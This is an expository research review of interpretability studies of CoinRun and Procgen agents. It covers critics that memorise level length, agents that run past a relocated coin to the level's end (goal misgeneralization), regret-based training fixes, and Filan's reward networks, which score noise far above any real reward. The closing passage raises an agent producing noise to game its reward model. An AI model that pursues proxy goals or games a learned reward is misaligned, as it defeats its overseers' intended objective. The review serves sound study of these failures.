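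In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) trained five kinds of agent on ten CoinRun levels, for a million steps each, and made saliency maps at five points during training. The maps for an agent with a curiosity bonus, which rewards it for reaching situations it can't yet predict, gradually settled on platform edges and collectibles. The maps for a DQN agent stayed diffuse. Readable maps after ten levels aren't clear evidence against the diversity hypothesis, because a map that highlights a coin would look the same if the agent had memorised what that part of the level looks like. Every agent trained on the same number of levels, so the differences between their maps don't show the effect of training variety.

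### A critic that counts the steps left

The value estimate of the agent trained on 100 levels rises smoothly from the start of a level to the coin. Hilton and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has memorised how many steps remain. They also found that the features behind the estimate focus on irrelevant background objects.

The smooth rise comes from discounting, since the agent almost never fails. In a level that takes 100 steps, the value climbs from 0.905 to 1 by about 0.001 per step, and it depends only on k, the number of steps left. A critic that wasn't trained on the level can't determine k until the end comes into view, so its estimate changes abruptly as coins and hazards enter and leave the screen.

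Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why training encourages this counting. They compare two levels of Ninja, another Procgen platform game, where the only reward is 10 points at the end. Both open with the same arrangement of platform and bombs, but the level with a black background takes the agent 24 steps and the one with a blue background takes 50. At a discount of 0.999, the true values are 9.76 and 9.51. A critic that ignored the background would have to give both screens the same estimate, and the best single estimate, 9.64, is off by about 0.12 for each. Learning that black means a higher value removes the error. Their agent, trained on 200 levels, gave the black level the higher estimate, although colour doesn't affect the reward.

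The same pattern appeared along a whole CoinRun level. The value estimate of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line, while that of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. These curves cover only one level, but other measurements are consistent with them. An opening screen doesn't show how long a level is, so a critic that doesn't recognise the level should give similar estimates for all opening screens. In Ninja and two other games, agents' estimates for the opening screens of 200 levels that all of them had trained on generally varied less the more levels an agent had trained on.

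A critic like this predicts reward well on its training levels without representing anything about where the reward comes from. If its estimate depends only on the scenery, deleting the coin from the screen would not change the estimate, and feature attribution would correctly assign the coin no influence. Training attribution could easily trace the estimate to the coins the agent took at the end of the same level, because the estimate is in effect a record of those earlier runs. For a critic with general features, feature attribution would show that the estimate depends on visible coins and saws, but the rewards that shaped it would be harder to identify because they are spread over thousands of levels.

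The memorised estimate should be too high on new levels. The 100-level agents almost always finish their training levels, so their critics have almost never had to predict failure, but they finish only 63% of new levels. If a typical new level takes 100 steps, its true value at the start is about 0.63 × 0.905 = 0.57, while a critic that treats it like a training level would output about 0.9.

### What the actor and the critic each keep

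An actor doesn't need information about a level's length. In both Ninja levels, for example, the correct action on the opening screen is to move right. Raileanu and Fergus argue that when the actor and critic share most of their layers, training the critic fills the shared features with level-specific detail that leads the actor to choose worse actions on new levels.

They first trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels of each Procgen game. Surprisingly, in most games, agents whose critics were less accurate at the end of training did better on new levels. Training on more levels makes values harder to predict and also improves generalization, so this correlation alone doesn't show that an accurate critic does harm.

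Raileanu and Fergus tested this more directly by changing what trains the actor. They gave the actor and the critic separate networks. An actor trained alone learns poorly from images, so they also trained its network to predict the advantage of each action. The advantage depends much less on the length of the level than the value does. On new CoinRun levels, the score rose from 8.6 to 9.2 out of 10, and to 9.4 when they added a penalty on actor features that reveal which of two screens came first in a level. Agents did worse on new levels when the separate actor network predicted the value instead of the advantage, which suggests that the value signal itself is a cause of poor generalization. The benefit varied between games and was very small in Maze.

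The separate critic's estimate still rose almost linearly with the number of steps taken in the CoinRun level, but this no longer affected the actor. An attribution of that estimate might therefore highlight scenery that doesn't affect the agent's choice of actions. This is less likely with Hilton and colleagues' agent, because its actor and critic share almost every layer.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game. For each network, they estimated the mutual information between the features and the level, which is how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about which level the agent is in. They then divided this by the information available in the screens.

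| PPO network | Share of the level information it keeps |
|---|---|
| Shared by actor and critic | 65% |
| Separate actor | 52% |
| Separate critic | 88% |

Separating the actor and critic thus lets the critic specialise in recognising levels and the actor in ignoring them. These results are averages over Procgen's games, estimated from samples of 4,096 steps, and Garcin and colleagues didn't vary the number of levels. A critic that counts steps would need information that identifies the level, but a critic could keep that information without using it to count steps.

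They use an invented assembly line to show why the actor and critic need different features. An agent inspects parts one by one and must accept good ones and reject defective ones. Accepting a defective part ends the episode. The ideal actor needs only whether the current part is defective, while the ideal critic needs the number of parts left, because that determines the remaining reward. An actor that received only the critic's features could not distinguish good parts from defective ones, so its best policy would be to reject everything.

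The critic also affects a separate actor by changing the data the actor collects. The actor's features contained 37% more information about value than a shared network's, although the actor was not trained to predict value. Its features captured about 90% of the value information in its screens, almost the same share as in the shared network, but the screens contained more of that information. Garcin and colleagues conclude that the critic's advantages had steered the actor towards situations that are easier to evaluate.

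They also give a limit on how much memorising levels can cost an agent:

average return on training levels − average return on all levels ≤ √(2D² · I / n)

Here n is the number of training levels, I is the mutual information between the actor's features and the level, and D is twice the largest value a state can have, so D = 2 if the coin is worth 1. I reaches its maximum, ln n, when the features identify every training level perfectly. In that case the limit is 0.61 with 100 levels and 0.03 with 100,000. Hilton and colleagues measured gaps in completion of 37 and 0.2 percentage points, respectively, which are well within these limits.

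An actor trained on 100,000 levels could recognise every one of them and still lose at most about 3 points on new levels. Success on new levels therefore doesn't prove that a network has stopped memorising, which matters for the diversity hypothesis. Hilton and colleagues leave open whether the hard-to-read features that arise without variety persist alongside the readable ones when training is highly varied.

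### Readable features that follow the wall

Training on varied levels may also make a network's more abstract features easier to interpret than Hilton and colleagues found. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, trained PPO agents on unlimited levels of four Procgen games, including CoinRun. They added a module that compresses the network's features to two dimensions and sorts screens into eight groups. In one of these games, Ninja, the groups correspond to situations such as walking along a ledge before jumping to a higher one.

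Fifteen people watched clips from the groups for Ninja and two other games and rated three statements, including whether the clips in a group showed the same skill and whether they matched its description. The average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5. The raters could see the descriptions, which makes agreement easier, and the module pulls similar screens closer together during training. Zhang and colleagues did not train a comparison agent on only a few levels, so the ratings show that readable groups can exist in a varied game, but not that variety produced them.

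One of the Ninja groups contains the end of the level, where the agent walks to the right-hand edge and touches a mushroom for the reward. Zhang and colleagues noticed that screens entered this group when the wall at the right-hand edge appeared, whether or not the mushroom was visible. In one episode, the agent walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time with the wall in view but not the mushroom, and its screens stayed in the group.

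Only a couple of episodes support this, but they show how a feature can be easy to read and still track a proxy. The label "touches the mushroom" fits the group's typical clips, and the agent had trained on as many levels as the generator could supply. More of these levels would not have helped, because the generator varies the ledges but always puts the wall and the mushroom together at the end. The training levels needed to vary the position of the goal, as Langosco and colleagues did in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in some training levels.

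## Moving the coin to test what the critic values

Two invented critics show what moving the coin can reveal. Let *coin* be 1 when the coin is on the screen and 0 otherwise, and let *wall* be the same for the end wall. The critics are

V_A = 0.8 + 0.15 · coin

V_B = 0.8 + 0.15 · wall

| What is on the screen | V_A | V_B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Coin and wall | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Coin only | 0.95 | 0.80 |
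| Wall only | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The coin and the wall always appear together in CoinRun's ordinary levels, so training covers only the first two rows, where the critics agree. Training corrects a critic using temporal-difference errors, which depend only on the rewards and the critic's own estimates. Both the rewards and the estimates are the same for the two critics at every step of these levels, so training can't favour one critic over the other.

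Integrated gradients with a zero baseline distinguishes the two critics. It attributes 0.15 to the coin and nothing to the wall in the first critic, and the reverse in the second. Both results correctly describe how the networks compute their estimates. But both critics learned from the same coin reward, and without it both would have learned to output zero. The wall's 0.15 therefore doesn't mean that walls give a reward. This is the simplest form of the collinearity that Hilton and colleagues suspected was behind their odd attributions.

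To see the last two rows, researchers need levels that the standard generator never produces.

### Agents that run past the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels of Procgen's CoinRun for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end, getting the reward only when they happened to touch the coin on the way.

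The researchers distinguish this from a capability failure, in which an agent stops playing well in a new setting. Here the agent kept its skills but appeared to pursue the wrong goal, which the 2022 version of their paper calls goal misgeneralization. By "goal" they mean a description that helps predict what the agent does. They don't assume that the network explicitly represents it.

How often an agent collects moved coins is a poor measure of whether it seeks them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 levels with an agent trained for the same number of steps. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a baseline that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and pressing right and down together got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the path. They attribute the difference of 3.63 percentage points to the trained agent's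 skill at avoiding hazards. In one of their levels, the agent keeps jumping against the end wall while the coin is visible behind it. Two of these researchers work for Aligned AI, a company with its own method for preventing this failure, but their finding about the standard agent agrees with the earlier study.

Jack Koch (posting as jbkjr) and Langosco (2021) also tested the published agent that Hilton's team had analysed. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post about the same project, they report that on the altered levels this agent, too, ignored the coin unless it ran into it.

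This result concerns only the actor. An agent could run past a coin even if its value estimate rose when the coin appeared. To check, jbkjr and Langosco applied the tools from *Understanding RL Vision* to the altered levels. The coin generally no longer received the positive attribution it had received in ordinary levels.

They also factorized the activations again, using screens from the altered levels. On ordinary levels, one direction had clearly picked out coins. On the altered levels, several directions had coins in many of their example patches, some together with saws or coloured ground, and none seemed to detect a coin regardless of its surroundings. The researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive.

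A critic can give a coin positive attribution in every ordinary level and none after the move without any change to its weights. Suppose that

V_C = 0.8 + 0.15 · coin · wall

On a normal final screen, the two features play the same role, so integrated gradients gives each of them 0.075. When the coin stands alone in the middle of a level, their product is zero and so is the coin's attribution. The original attribution was correct for the final screen, but it did not predict how the critic would value a coin elsewhere.

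jbkjr and Langosco plotted the value estimate over one complete run with a moved coin. It rose much more when the far wall came into view than in response to the coin. They thought it plausible, but not certain, that the critic reacted to the coin at all, and a single run isn't enough to settle the question.

### Hilton's reply

Jacob Hilton, who led the work on *Understanding RL Vision*, commented under the post. He agreed that "trying to get to the end of the level" best described the agent's behaviour, but raised several problems with the analysis of its network.

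The first was a mismatch between two versions of the game. Hilton's team had trained the network on the original CoinRun, but the levels with moved coins came from Procgen's version, which doesn't draw the speed squares in the corner. The screens were therefore less familiar to the network than the researchers had realised. This could affect the coin direction in particular, because it also responds to the white square that marks full speed to the right, and that response would disappear on Procgen's screens wherever the coin was. Hilton pointed out that his team had published weights and interfaces for both versions, so the researchers could measure the effect of the mismatch.

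Hilton's second point was that jbkjr and Langosco had used the altered levels both to find the most important directions and to compute the attributions. If the coin still affected the value estimate, but more weakly, the factorization might no longer select its direction, and the display would show no coin feature even though the coin had some attribution. He suggested finding the directions on ordinary levels, keeping them fixed, and computing their attributions on the altered levels.

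He also asked why the coin direction might have less attribution after the move. The layers up to 2b might respond less strongly to the coin, or the later layers might give the same response less influence on the value estimate. With invented numbers, the two explanations look like this:

| Case | Coin activation | Average slope of the value estimate | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
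| Coin moved, weaker detection | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Coin moved, weaker influence | 2 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

An attribution map can't distinguish the last two rows, but recording the detector's activation would. In the first, the detector partly depends on what surrounds the coin. In the second, the network still detects the coin, but the later layers give it little weight. Hilton expected a mixture of the two.

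Finally, he said that example patches can mislead, as they had for his team's "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" direction. A direction with only a small weight on coins can still have coins in most of its patches, so several directions with mostly coin patches are weak evidence that the network's coin detector is split among them.

Later work addressed only the first of these points, and only indirectly. For the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues trained their own network on Procgen's CoinRun and tested that, so the mismatch didn't arise. They don't report fixing the directions on ordinary levels, or separating weaker detection from weaker influence. The LessWrong copy of the post has five comments, including Hilton's, but none from the researchers. The weights of Hilton's networks are still a good starting point for both checks, because they include a model for each of the 16 Procgen games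 as well as the original one.

### Testing the critic directly

The 2022 paper replaced the hidden-layer attributions with simpler tests of the whole critic. In the first, Langosco and colleagues compared the value estimate with and without a coin at different stages of a level, using a sample of 950. This comparison requires no baseline or labelled directions. Removing the coin from a final screen would lower V_A by 0.15 and leave V_B unchanged. Testing at different stages matters because a critic like V_C responds to the coin only near the wall, so it would look like V_A if tested only at the end of the level.

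The researchers also mapped the gradient of the value estimate with respect to each pixel. On both ordinary and altered levels, the end wall stood out strongly, and the coin, enemies and saws stood out occasionally. They concluded that the wall appeared to influence the critic more than the coin did, but that they could not rule out some influence from the coin using the maps alone.

The maps also don't show whether the wall raises or lowers the value estimate. The researchers used only the size of the gradient because its sign was hard to interpret (saws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate). They then divided each map by its own largest value, so a screen where the wall has a gradient of 0.04 and the coin 0.02 gives the same map as one where the gradients are 0.004 and 0.002, although the critic is ten times as sensitive on the first screen. A gradient can also miss a coin whose effect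 has saturated, as in the earlier example of a coin detector. The maps can rule out a critic that depends on the coin alone, but they can't measure how much each object contributes.

The other test separated the goal of always moving right from the goal of reaching the wall. In ordinary levels, both lead to the same place because the wall stops the character. Langosco and colleagues let the character walk through the wall and recorded what the agent did in a sample of 114. The actor kept moving right, past the point where the critic's estimate was highest.

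The actor and critic therefore had different proxies. The actor behaved as if the goal were to move right, while the critic gave the highest value to a place that the actor then left. An agent that chose its actions by looking for the highest value estimate would have stopped there. The screens beyond the wall are unlike any in training, so the critic's lower estimates there might partly reflect unfamiliar scenery. That would weaken the claim that the critic specifically values the wall, but the actor and critic would still be inconsistent, because the actor received the same screens and kept going.

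### Why the actor and critic can follow different proxies

In most of CoinRun, the best action is to move right whether the end of the level is near or far, so an actor can do well with that one rule. But the critic has to output a higher number as the end approaches, so it needs something on the screen that shows how much of the level is left. The end wall is a large and reliable sign of this.

| Screen | Useful action | Correct value (invented) |
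|---|---|---|
| Middle of a level | Right | 0.80 |
| End wall in view | Right | 0.95 |

A wall detector therefore reduces the critic's error but is of little use to the actor. Relatedly, Koch and colleagues suggest that the actor learns "move right" as a proxy because it is simple to express in terms of actions, while "go to the coin" requires finding an object and choosing actions accordingly. They expect a proxy to be more likely when it is simpler than the true reward, when it is available more often, or when the reward is hard to predict without it.

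PPO's objective has no term that makes the actor and critic outputs agree, and each output can combine the shared features in its own way. If the layer before the outputs contains both a wall feature and a coin feature, the critic can give the wall a large weight while the actor ignores both. Ordinary levels don't penalize errors in either output's proxy for the coin, because the wall, the coin and the furthest point to the right are all in the same place.

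Garcin and colleagues, comparing separate and shared networks, also measured how much information the features contain about two successive screens. The separate actor's features contained 23% more information than a shared network's about which action the agent had taken between the screens, while the separate critic's contained 48% less. The critic's features contained 324% more information than the shared network's about whether two screens followed each other, while the actor's contained 96% less. The agent in the permeable-wall test had a shared body, so these figures don't directly explain its behaviour, but they do show that the two training signals favour different information.

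The critic's proxy can still affect the actor if training continues. Suppose V_A or V_B is the critic when an agent starts training on levels with moved coins, with the coin's reward scaled to 1. The temporal-difference error for each event is:

| Event in a level with a moved coin | Error with V_A | Error with V_B |
|---|---|---|
| The coin comes into view | +0.149 | −0.001 |
| The agent passes the coin and it leaves the screen | −0.151 | −0.001 |
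| The agent takes the coin | +0.050 | +0.200 |
| The wall comes into view without the coin | −0.001 | +0.149 |

With V_A, the actor learns from approaching the coin and from leaving it behind, even before it has collected a moved coin. With V_B, it learns about the coin only by touching it, and the critic also reinforces unrewarded actions that bring the wall into view. At first, this mistake would act like a reward for reaching the wall, but further training would correct it because the agent would reach the wall and then receive no reward for the rest of the level.

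### Training with a few moved coins

To find out how many training levels need a randomly placed coin, Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the levels, then tested them all on levels where it was always placed randomly. They counted levels where an agent died or got stuck separately from levels where it reached the end without the coin. Agents reached the end without the coin less often as the share of altered training levels rose, and 2% was enough to cut this failure to roughly a third of its original frequency.

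However, failures of the first kind became more frequent. An agent that goes after the coin may have to take detours or turn back, which exposes it to more hazards, but the experiment doesn't show whether this caused the increase. The result supports the view that the agents learned to seek the coin, but not that they played better in every respect.

If the agent misses the coin in 2% of levels, those levels can make up much more than 2% of the training data. For example, if an ordinary level takes 100 steps and an agent that misses the coin waits at the wall until the limit of 1,000 steps, two missed levels in every hundred provide 2,000 of the 11,800 steps, or 17%. Those steps include long stretches in which the wall is in view and the agent receives no reward.

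Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment and found the same preference for the end of the level. They then trained an agent with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. In these training levels, running to the end was no longer a perfect substitute for finding the coin. This agent could cope with coins anywhere in the level, although it had never trained with one in the first 80%.

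Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that nobody had tried shares below 2% in CoinRun, so an agent may need less variety than that. They also give a theoretical reason to expect a threshold. Let α be the share of training levels in which the proxy and the true goal lead to different behaviour, and suppose that training stops once the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that follows the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on each level where the two differ and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training may therefore end with an agent that follows only the proxy, though this doesn't guarantee that it will.

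Armstrong and colleagues' agent missed the coin in about 41% of altered levels. If 2% of training levels are altered, ignoring the coin lowers its average success rate by 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8 percentage points. By comparison, Hilton's agent failed about 0.5% of its levels in total. If only 0.1% of levels are altered, the drop is 0.04 points, which is much smaller than that 0.5% failure rate, and training could easily leave the behavior uncorrected.

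Abdel Sadek and colleagues then varied the share from 0.001% to 10% in three simple grid-maze games. Ordinary training needed about 10% in a game where the cheese usually lies in one corner and in a game with keys and chests, but only about 1% in a game where the cheese usually lies on a dish. The 2% in CoinRun falls within this range, though the threshold evidently depends on the game and the proxy.

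They also tested training methods that look for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward on that level. An agent that follows the proxy has high regret on exactly the levels that reveal this, so these methods replay those levels more often. In the corner game, every version they tried worked when 1% of the levels were altered. But the methods depend on good estimates of regret, and in the game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were biased. If altered levels never occur, replay can't help, and the method has to be able to create them.

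### Which features of a goal carry over

Altered levels change what an agent learns by separating the true goal from its proxies. When training doesn't separate them, something else must determine which features the agent follows. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using PPO agents in small mazes. The goal in each maze was an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes. They trained 108 agents, each on one such object or on two in succession. They then put 276 pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which object each agent reached first in 100 attempts.

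Agents trained on one goal ranked objects fairly consistently, even though they had never had to choose between them before. The researchers scored each object for each agent using three quarters of the pairs. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often.

Shape usually affected these rankings more than colour. The cross was the strongest feature, and black, also the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest. Not all such agents favour shape, however. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a yellow gem in Procgen's Maze and found that it preferred a yellow star to a red gem.

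Training history also affected what the agent valued. It still valued features of the first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and the second goal's new feature gained much less value than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which each feature has a value and an agent's interest in an object depends on the sum of the values of its features. In a simplified form that ignores interactions between features, training on a goal changes the value vᵢ of each of its features to

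vᵢ + sᵢ² · (T − total) / (sum of s² over the goal's features)

Here sᵢ is the salience of feature i (how readily the agent learns from it), *total* is the current sum of the goal's feature values, and T is the level at which training stops increasing that sum.

They didn't apply the model to CoinRun, but it gives a simple account of how a coin and a wall could share the credit for one reward if we set T = 1 and treat the final screen of a level as a goal with both features.

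| Starting point | Coin's value after training | Wall's value after training |
|---|---|---|
| Equal salience, no earlier training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wall twice as salient | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Wall already has a value of 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the wall alone accounts for the expected reward, so the agent learns nothing about the coin no matter how often it collects one. V_B is the critic for this case. Judging by the model, the expected reward can also be split between the features, which fits a critic that responds mainly to the wall and perhaps a little to the coin.

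The full model correctly predicted an agent's preferred object from its training history in 87.7% of clear cases. It had 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, some of which trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. A version that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well, so order had a real but small effect overall. Each agent came from a single training run, and all used the same type of network. Brown and Young also measured only the objects that the agents reached, which tests the actor. Their networks had a value output on the same shared layers, and the permeable wall in CoinRun is a reason to test that output separately.

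## Networks trained to predict the CoinRun reward itself

A critic learns about the coin mostly through its own value estimates for later steps, so it can come to value the end wall instead. A network that predicts the immediate reward has a simpler task, because its target is 10 on the step when the character touches the coin and 0 on every other step, with no discounting or later estimates. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024), a Berkeley doctoral thesis, describes networks of this kind, which Filan studied with Pavel Czempin and Adam Gleave. If critics are hard to interpret because of the long route from reward to value, these networks should be much easier.

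### Earlier readings of learned reward functions

Researchers usually train a reward network, for example on people's comparisons of an agent's behaviour, when nobody can write the reward down. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) chose the easier case of a known reward so that they could check what the network had learned. In their gridworld, a goal block appears in one of two corners, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for moving onto it. The network receives the screens before and after each step.

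The game's code finds the goal in the first screen and checks whether the agent covers it in the second. But a gradient map showed that the network depended almost entirely on the second screen. The researchers guessed that it had learned a shortcut of outputting 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if not. This gives the right answer on ordinary screens because the agent hides the block when it arrives. To distinguish the two rules, the researchers used hand-made screens on which the rules give different answers.

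| Second screen | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Agent on one goal block, another in view | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Agent on one goal block, many others in view | 1 | Negative |

Despite this shortcut, a PPO agent trained on the network's output in a gridworld with a goal block in both corners earned almost as much true reward as an agent trained directly on the true reward. The network's output was about 0 for reaching a block and slightly below 0 otherwise, so reaching a block was still the best option.

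Experiments on Atari games gave a similar result. In Seaquest, the reward network responded mainly to the score display, which changes as soon as the agent earns a point. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the predictions became much noisier, but an agent trained on them still scored 540, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, build on a known reason why a wrong-looking reward can be harmless. For any function Φ of the screen, the altered reward

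r′ = r + γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

ranks all policies in the same order as r, where x and x′ are the screens before and after the step. (Φ has to be 0 once an episode has ended.) This is called potential shaping. With a critic's estimate as Φ, r′ is the temporal-difference error.

Suppose the coin gives a reward of 1 and Φ is 0.15 whenever the end wall is in view. The altered reward is then about 0.15 when the wall appears, slightly negative on each step from then until the coin, and 0.85 at the coin. An attribution map would correctly show a reward for the wall, but the agent would gain nothing by going to the wall without taking the coin.

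Jenner and Gleave therefore search for the Φ that makes a learned reward simplest, for instance by minimizing its average size. They then visualize the result. In gridworlds, this recovered a single rewarded square from rewards that shaping had made unreadable. Rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons stayed noisy, and Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise probably reflects real errors.

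### The CoinRun networks

For CoinRun, Filan collected about a million steps from a trained agent's play and kept a tenth of them for testing. The agent reached the coin in 93.6% of the 9,925 levels, so only 0.93% of the steps had a reward. Always guessing the average reward would give a mean squared error of 0.92.

The network receives the screens before and after a step and outputs one predicted reward for each possible action. Training adjusts only the output for the action the agent took. The network has five convolutional layers with 96 to 384 channels each, far more than in Hilton's critic, because Filan wanted it to have room for every relevant quantity. After these layers, it averages each channel over the whole screen and computes each prediction as a weighted sum of these averages.

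One network trained for 15 passes through the data and reached a test error of 0.046, and another trained for 40 passes and reached 0.038. Both errors are about 5% of the error from always predicting the average reward. On 10,000 steps containing 93 coins, a network that missed about five coins completely and predicted everything else perfectly would have an error of 0.046. Results varied a lot between training runs, and these two networks came from several attempts.

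Networks do not always learn to predict reward this well. *DreamSmooth* (2023) finds that the reward predictors in model-based agents, which learn to simulate their environment, often fail to predict rare rewards at all. A likely cause is the squared-error loss. If a network predicts a reward of 10 one step too early, its squared error is 100 for the false prediction and another 100 for the missed reward, while predicting no reward gives a total of only 100. Filan's networks avoid much of this uncertainty about timing because they receive the screens before and after the step.

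### Inputs with absurdly high rewards

Filan first tried optimizing images. In *Understanding RL Vision*, this method had produced only clouds of colour for layer 2b of the critic. Starting from noise, Filan ran 512 optimization steps with small random shifts and got pairs of screens with predicted rewards between 200 and 1,200, although the game never gives a reward above 10 in a single step. One pair, with a predicted reward of 724, contained no recognisable coin or character, only high-contrast shapes that stayed in the same place while their colour changed from yellow and pink to cyan.

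A plain pink screen followed by a plain cyan one did not get a high prediction, so the colours alone did not explain the score. Scrambling the pixels of the optimized images lowered the predictions to between 2 and 18, so the mix of pixel values did not explain the score either.

In a second version, the optimization began from real steps on which the character took the coin. A fuzzy patch formed around the character and the coin and spread until it filled the screen. The predicted reward was 50 after 8 optimization steps and 1,401 after 128. When Filan first moved the character and the coin to the left, the patch formed around them there, so the network responds to these two objects and not simply to the centre of the screen.

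The predictions can get this large partly because the network averages over 4,096 screen positions, so its output is a constant plus an equally weighted contribution from each position. If a real coin produced its predicted reward of 10 through a response at 400 positions, a screen with the same response everywhere would score about 100, even though no position responded more strongly than it does to a coin. Reaching 724 would take a response about seven times as strong. This structure would also make it possible to split each prediction exactly among positions without integrated gradients, but the thesis doesn't do this.

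Since the optimized images looked like noise, Filan also tried pure noise as input, and edited 16 real steps by hand in two ways. One edit moved the character and the coin left together, away from the end wall. The other put the coin above the character, which jumped up to touch it. The table gives the average predictions.

| Input | Correct reward | 15-pass network | 40-pass network |
|---|---|---|---|
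| Real step that reaches the coin | 10 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Character and coin moved left | 10 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Coin touched from below | 10 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Two different noise images | 0 | 7.3 | 40.1 |
| The same noise image twice | 0 | 9.9 | 70.5 |

The network with the lower test error predicted a far higher reward for noise. Test error measures accuracy only on ordinary play, which never includes noise.

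The drop in predicted reward from 9.7 to 6.0 after the move to the left is probably due to the change in the coin's surroundings. The network applies the same filters everywhere and then averages, so a pattern's location on the screen hardly matters, except near the edges, but what is next to it does. Losing the end wall, or some other detail next to the coin, seems to have lowered the prediction.

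The network's failure on coins touched from below is clearer, because the picture looks natural to a person. In ordinary levels the coin rests on the ground, so the network had little or no training data for this kind of contact.

Before these tests, Filan tried more edits on a smaller network that received only one screen and an action. They included removing the coin or the character, adding many coins, replacing the coin with an enemy, extending the platform where the wall should be, and painting the background in the coin's colours. The thesis gives no figures, but most of these edits did not cause a wrong prediction, which suggests that the smaller network used the coin, the character and their arrangement to some extent.

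### Looking for the distance to the coin

A network could predict the reward perfectly by computing the distance between the character and the coin and checking whether it is small enough. Filan looked for this distance with linear probes, which are weighted sums of a layer's activations, fitted to predict some quantity. If a probe predicts the quantity well, the layer contains it in a simple form. These probes used each channel's average activation over the screen. The table gives their squared error on the 15-pass network.

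| Activations used | All screens | Screens with the coin nearby |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the average) | 17.2 | 1.83 |
| Second layer | 15.4 | 1.64 |
| Third layer | 11.4 | 0.86 |
| Fourth layer | 17.7 | 1.63 |
| Fifth layer | 17.1 | 1.82 |

The third layer contains some information about distance, and the last layer contains almost none. The 40-pass network gave nearly the same pattern. Probes on untrained networks did no better than guessing. Filan also trained a network on Heist, where the agent collects keys to reach a diamond, and found only imprecise traces of the distance to the diamond.

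These results are weaker evidence against the network than they seem. Each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels, so a unit in the last layer depends on a window of only 11 by 11 pixels. When the coin and the character are further apart than that, no unit's window contains both, and averaging over the screen then discards where each one was. The network could hardly represent such distances however it was trained, though probes may have picked up something related, such as how much of the end wall is in view. To predict the reward, the network only needs to detect contact, which fits inside a small window. The case where the character touches the coin from below is better evidence against the network than its failure to represent distance, because it shows that the contact detector is faulty.

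Filan also worries that the network might represent some unusual function of the distance, which would be good enough for a yes-or-no decision but which the probes would miss. To check how probes behave when the right intermediate quantities are known, Filan uses an artificial task called "dots and distances". Each image contains two red, two blue and two green dots, and the network predicts the average distance between dots of the same colour. Two networks reached test errors of 0.0052 and 0.0055, compared with 0.0166 for guessing.

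Probes for the three separate distances improved towards the last layer, where their error was about 0.025, half the 0.050 from guessing. So probe results can be mediocre even for a network that has to work out distances. But these networks had only partly learned the task, and their error was still about a third of that from guessing, so the comparison can't show how well probes would do on a network that had learned it well.

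### Retraining on the mistakes

An obvious fix is to add the misjudged inputs to the training data. From the fifth pass onwards, Filan took the game steps with the highest predicted reward, optimized them for 16 iterations to raise that prediction further, and trained the network to output 0 for the results. The method was hard to get working, and only one run succeeded. Its test error was 0.109, more than twice that of the earlier networks.

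The repair worked on noise, where the prediction fell to about 0. New optimized inputs made in the same way got a prediction of about 21, compared with about 100 before. Predictions on the edited steps did not improve. They were 4.6 when the character and coin were moved left and 0.03 when the coin was touched from below. The best probe was also slightly worse than before. Filan notes that the higher test error may be partly responsible.

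The 0 labels could also be a problem. The optimized inputs began as high-scoring steps, many of which must have shown the character taking the coin, and some of the last ones still looked like a character landing on a coin. Labelling those 0 would teach the network to ignore the event it should detect.

Filan concludes that the networks don't adequately represent the relevant features, that they mispredict badly on unfamiliar screens, and that the tools don't show what the networks compute instead. The thesis also suggests that the tools rest on a false assumption, that networks represent understandable features as directions in their activations. The mispredictions are well established, but the broader suggestion goes further than the evidence supports, because the task doesn't require the main feature that was probed for and the architecture can barely compute it.

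### From a reward network to an agent's goals

In the thesis abstract, Filan concludes that if networks like these are models of the "motivation systems" of trained policies, such policies may competently pursue the wrong objectives in richer environments. Filan is particularly worried about noise, because an agent that acted on these predictions and could produce noise for itself might do so instead of anything useful.

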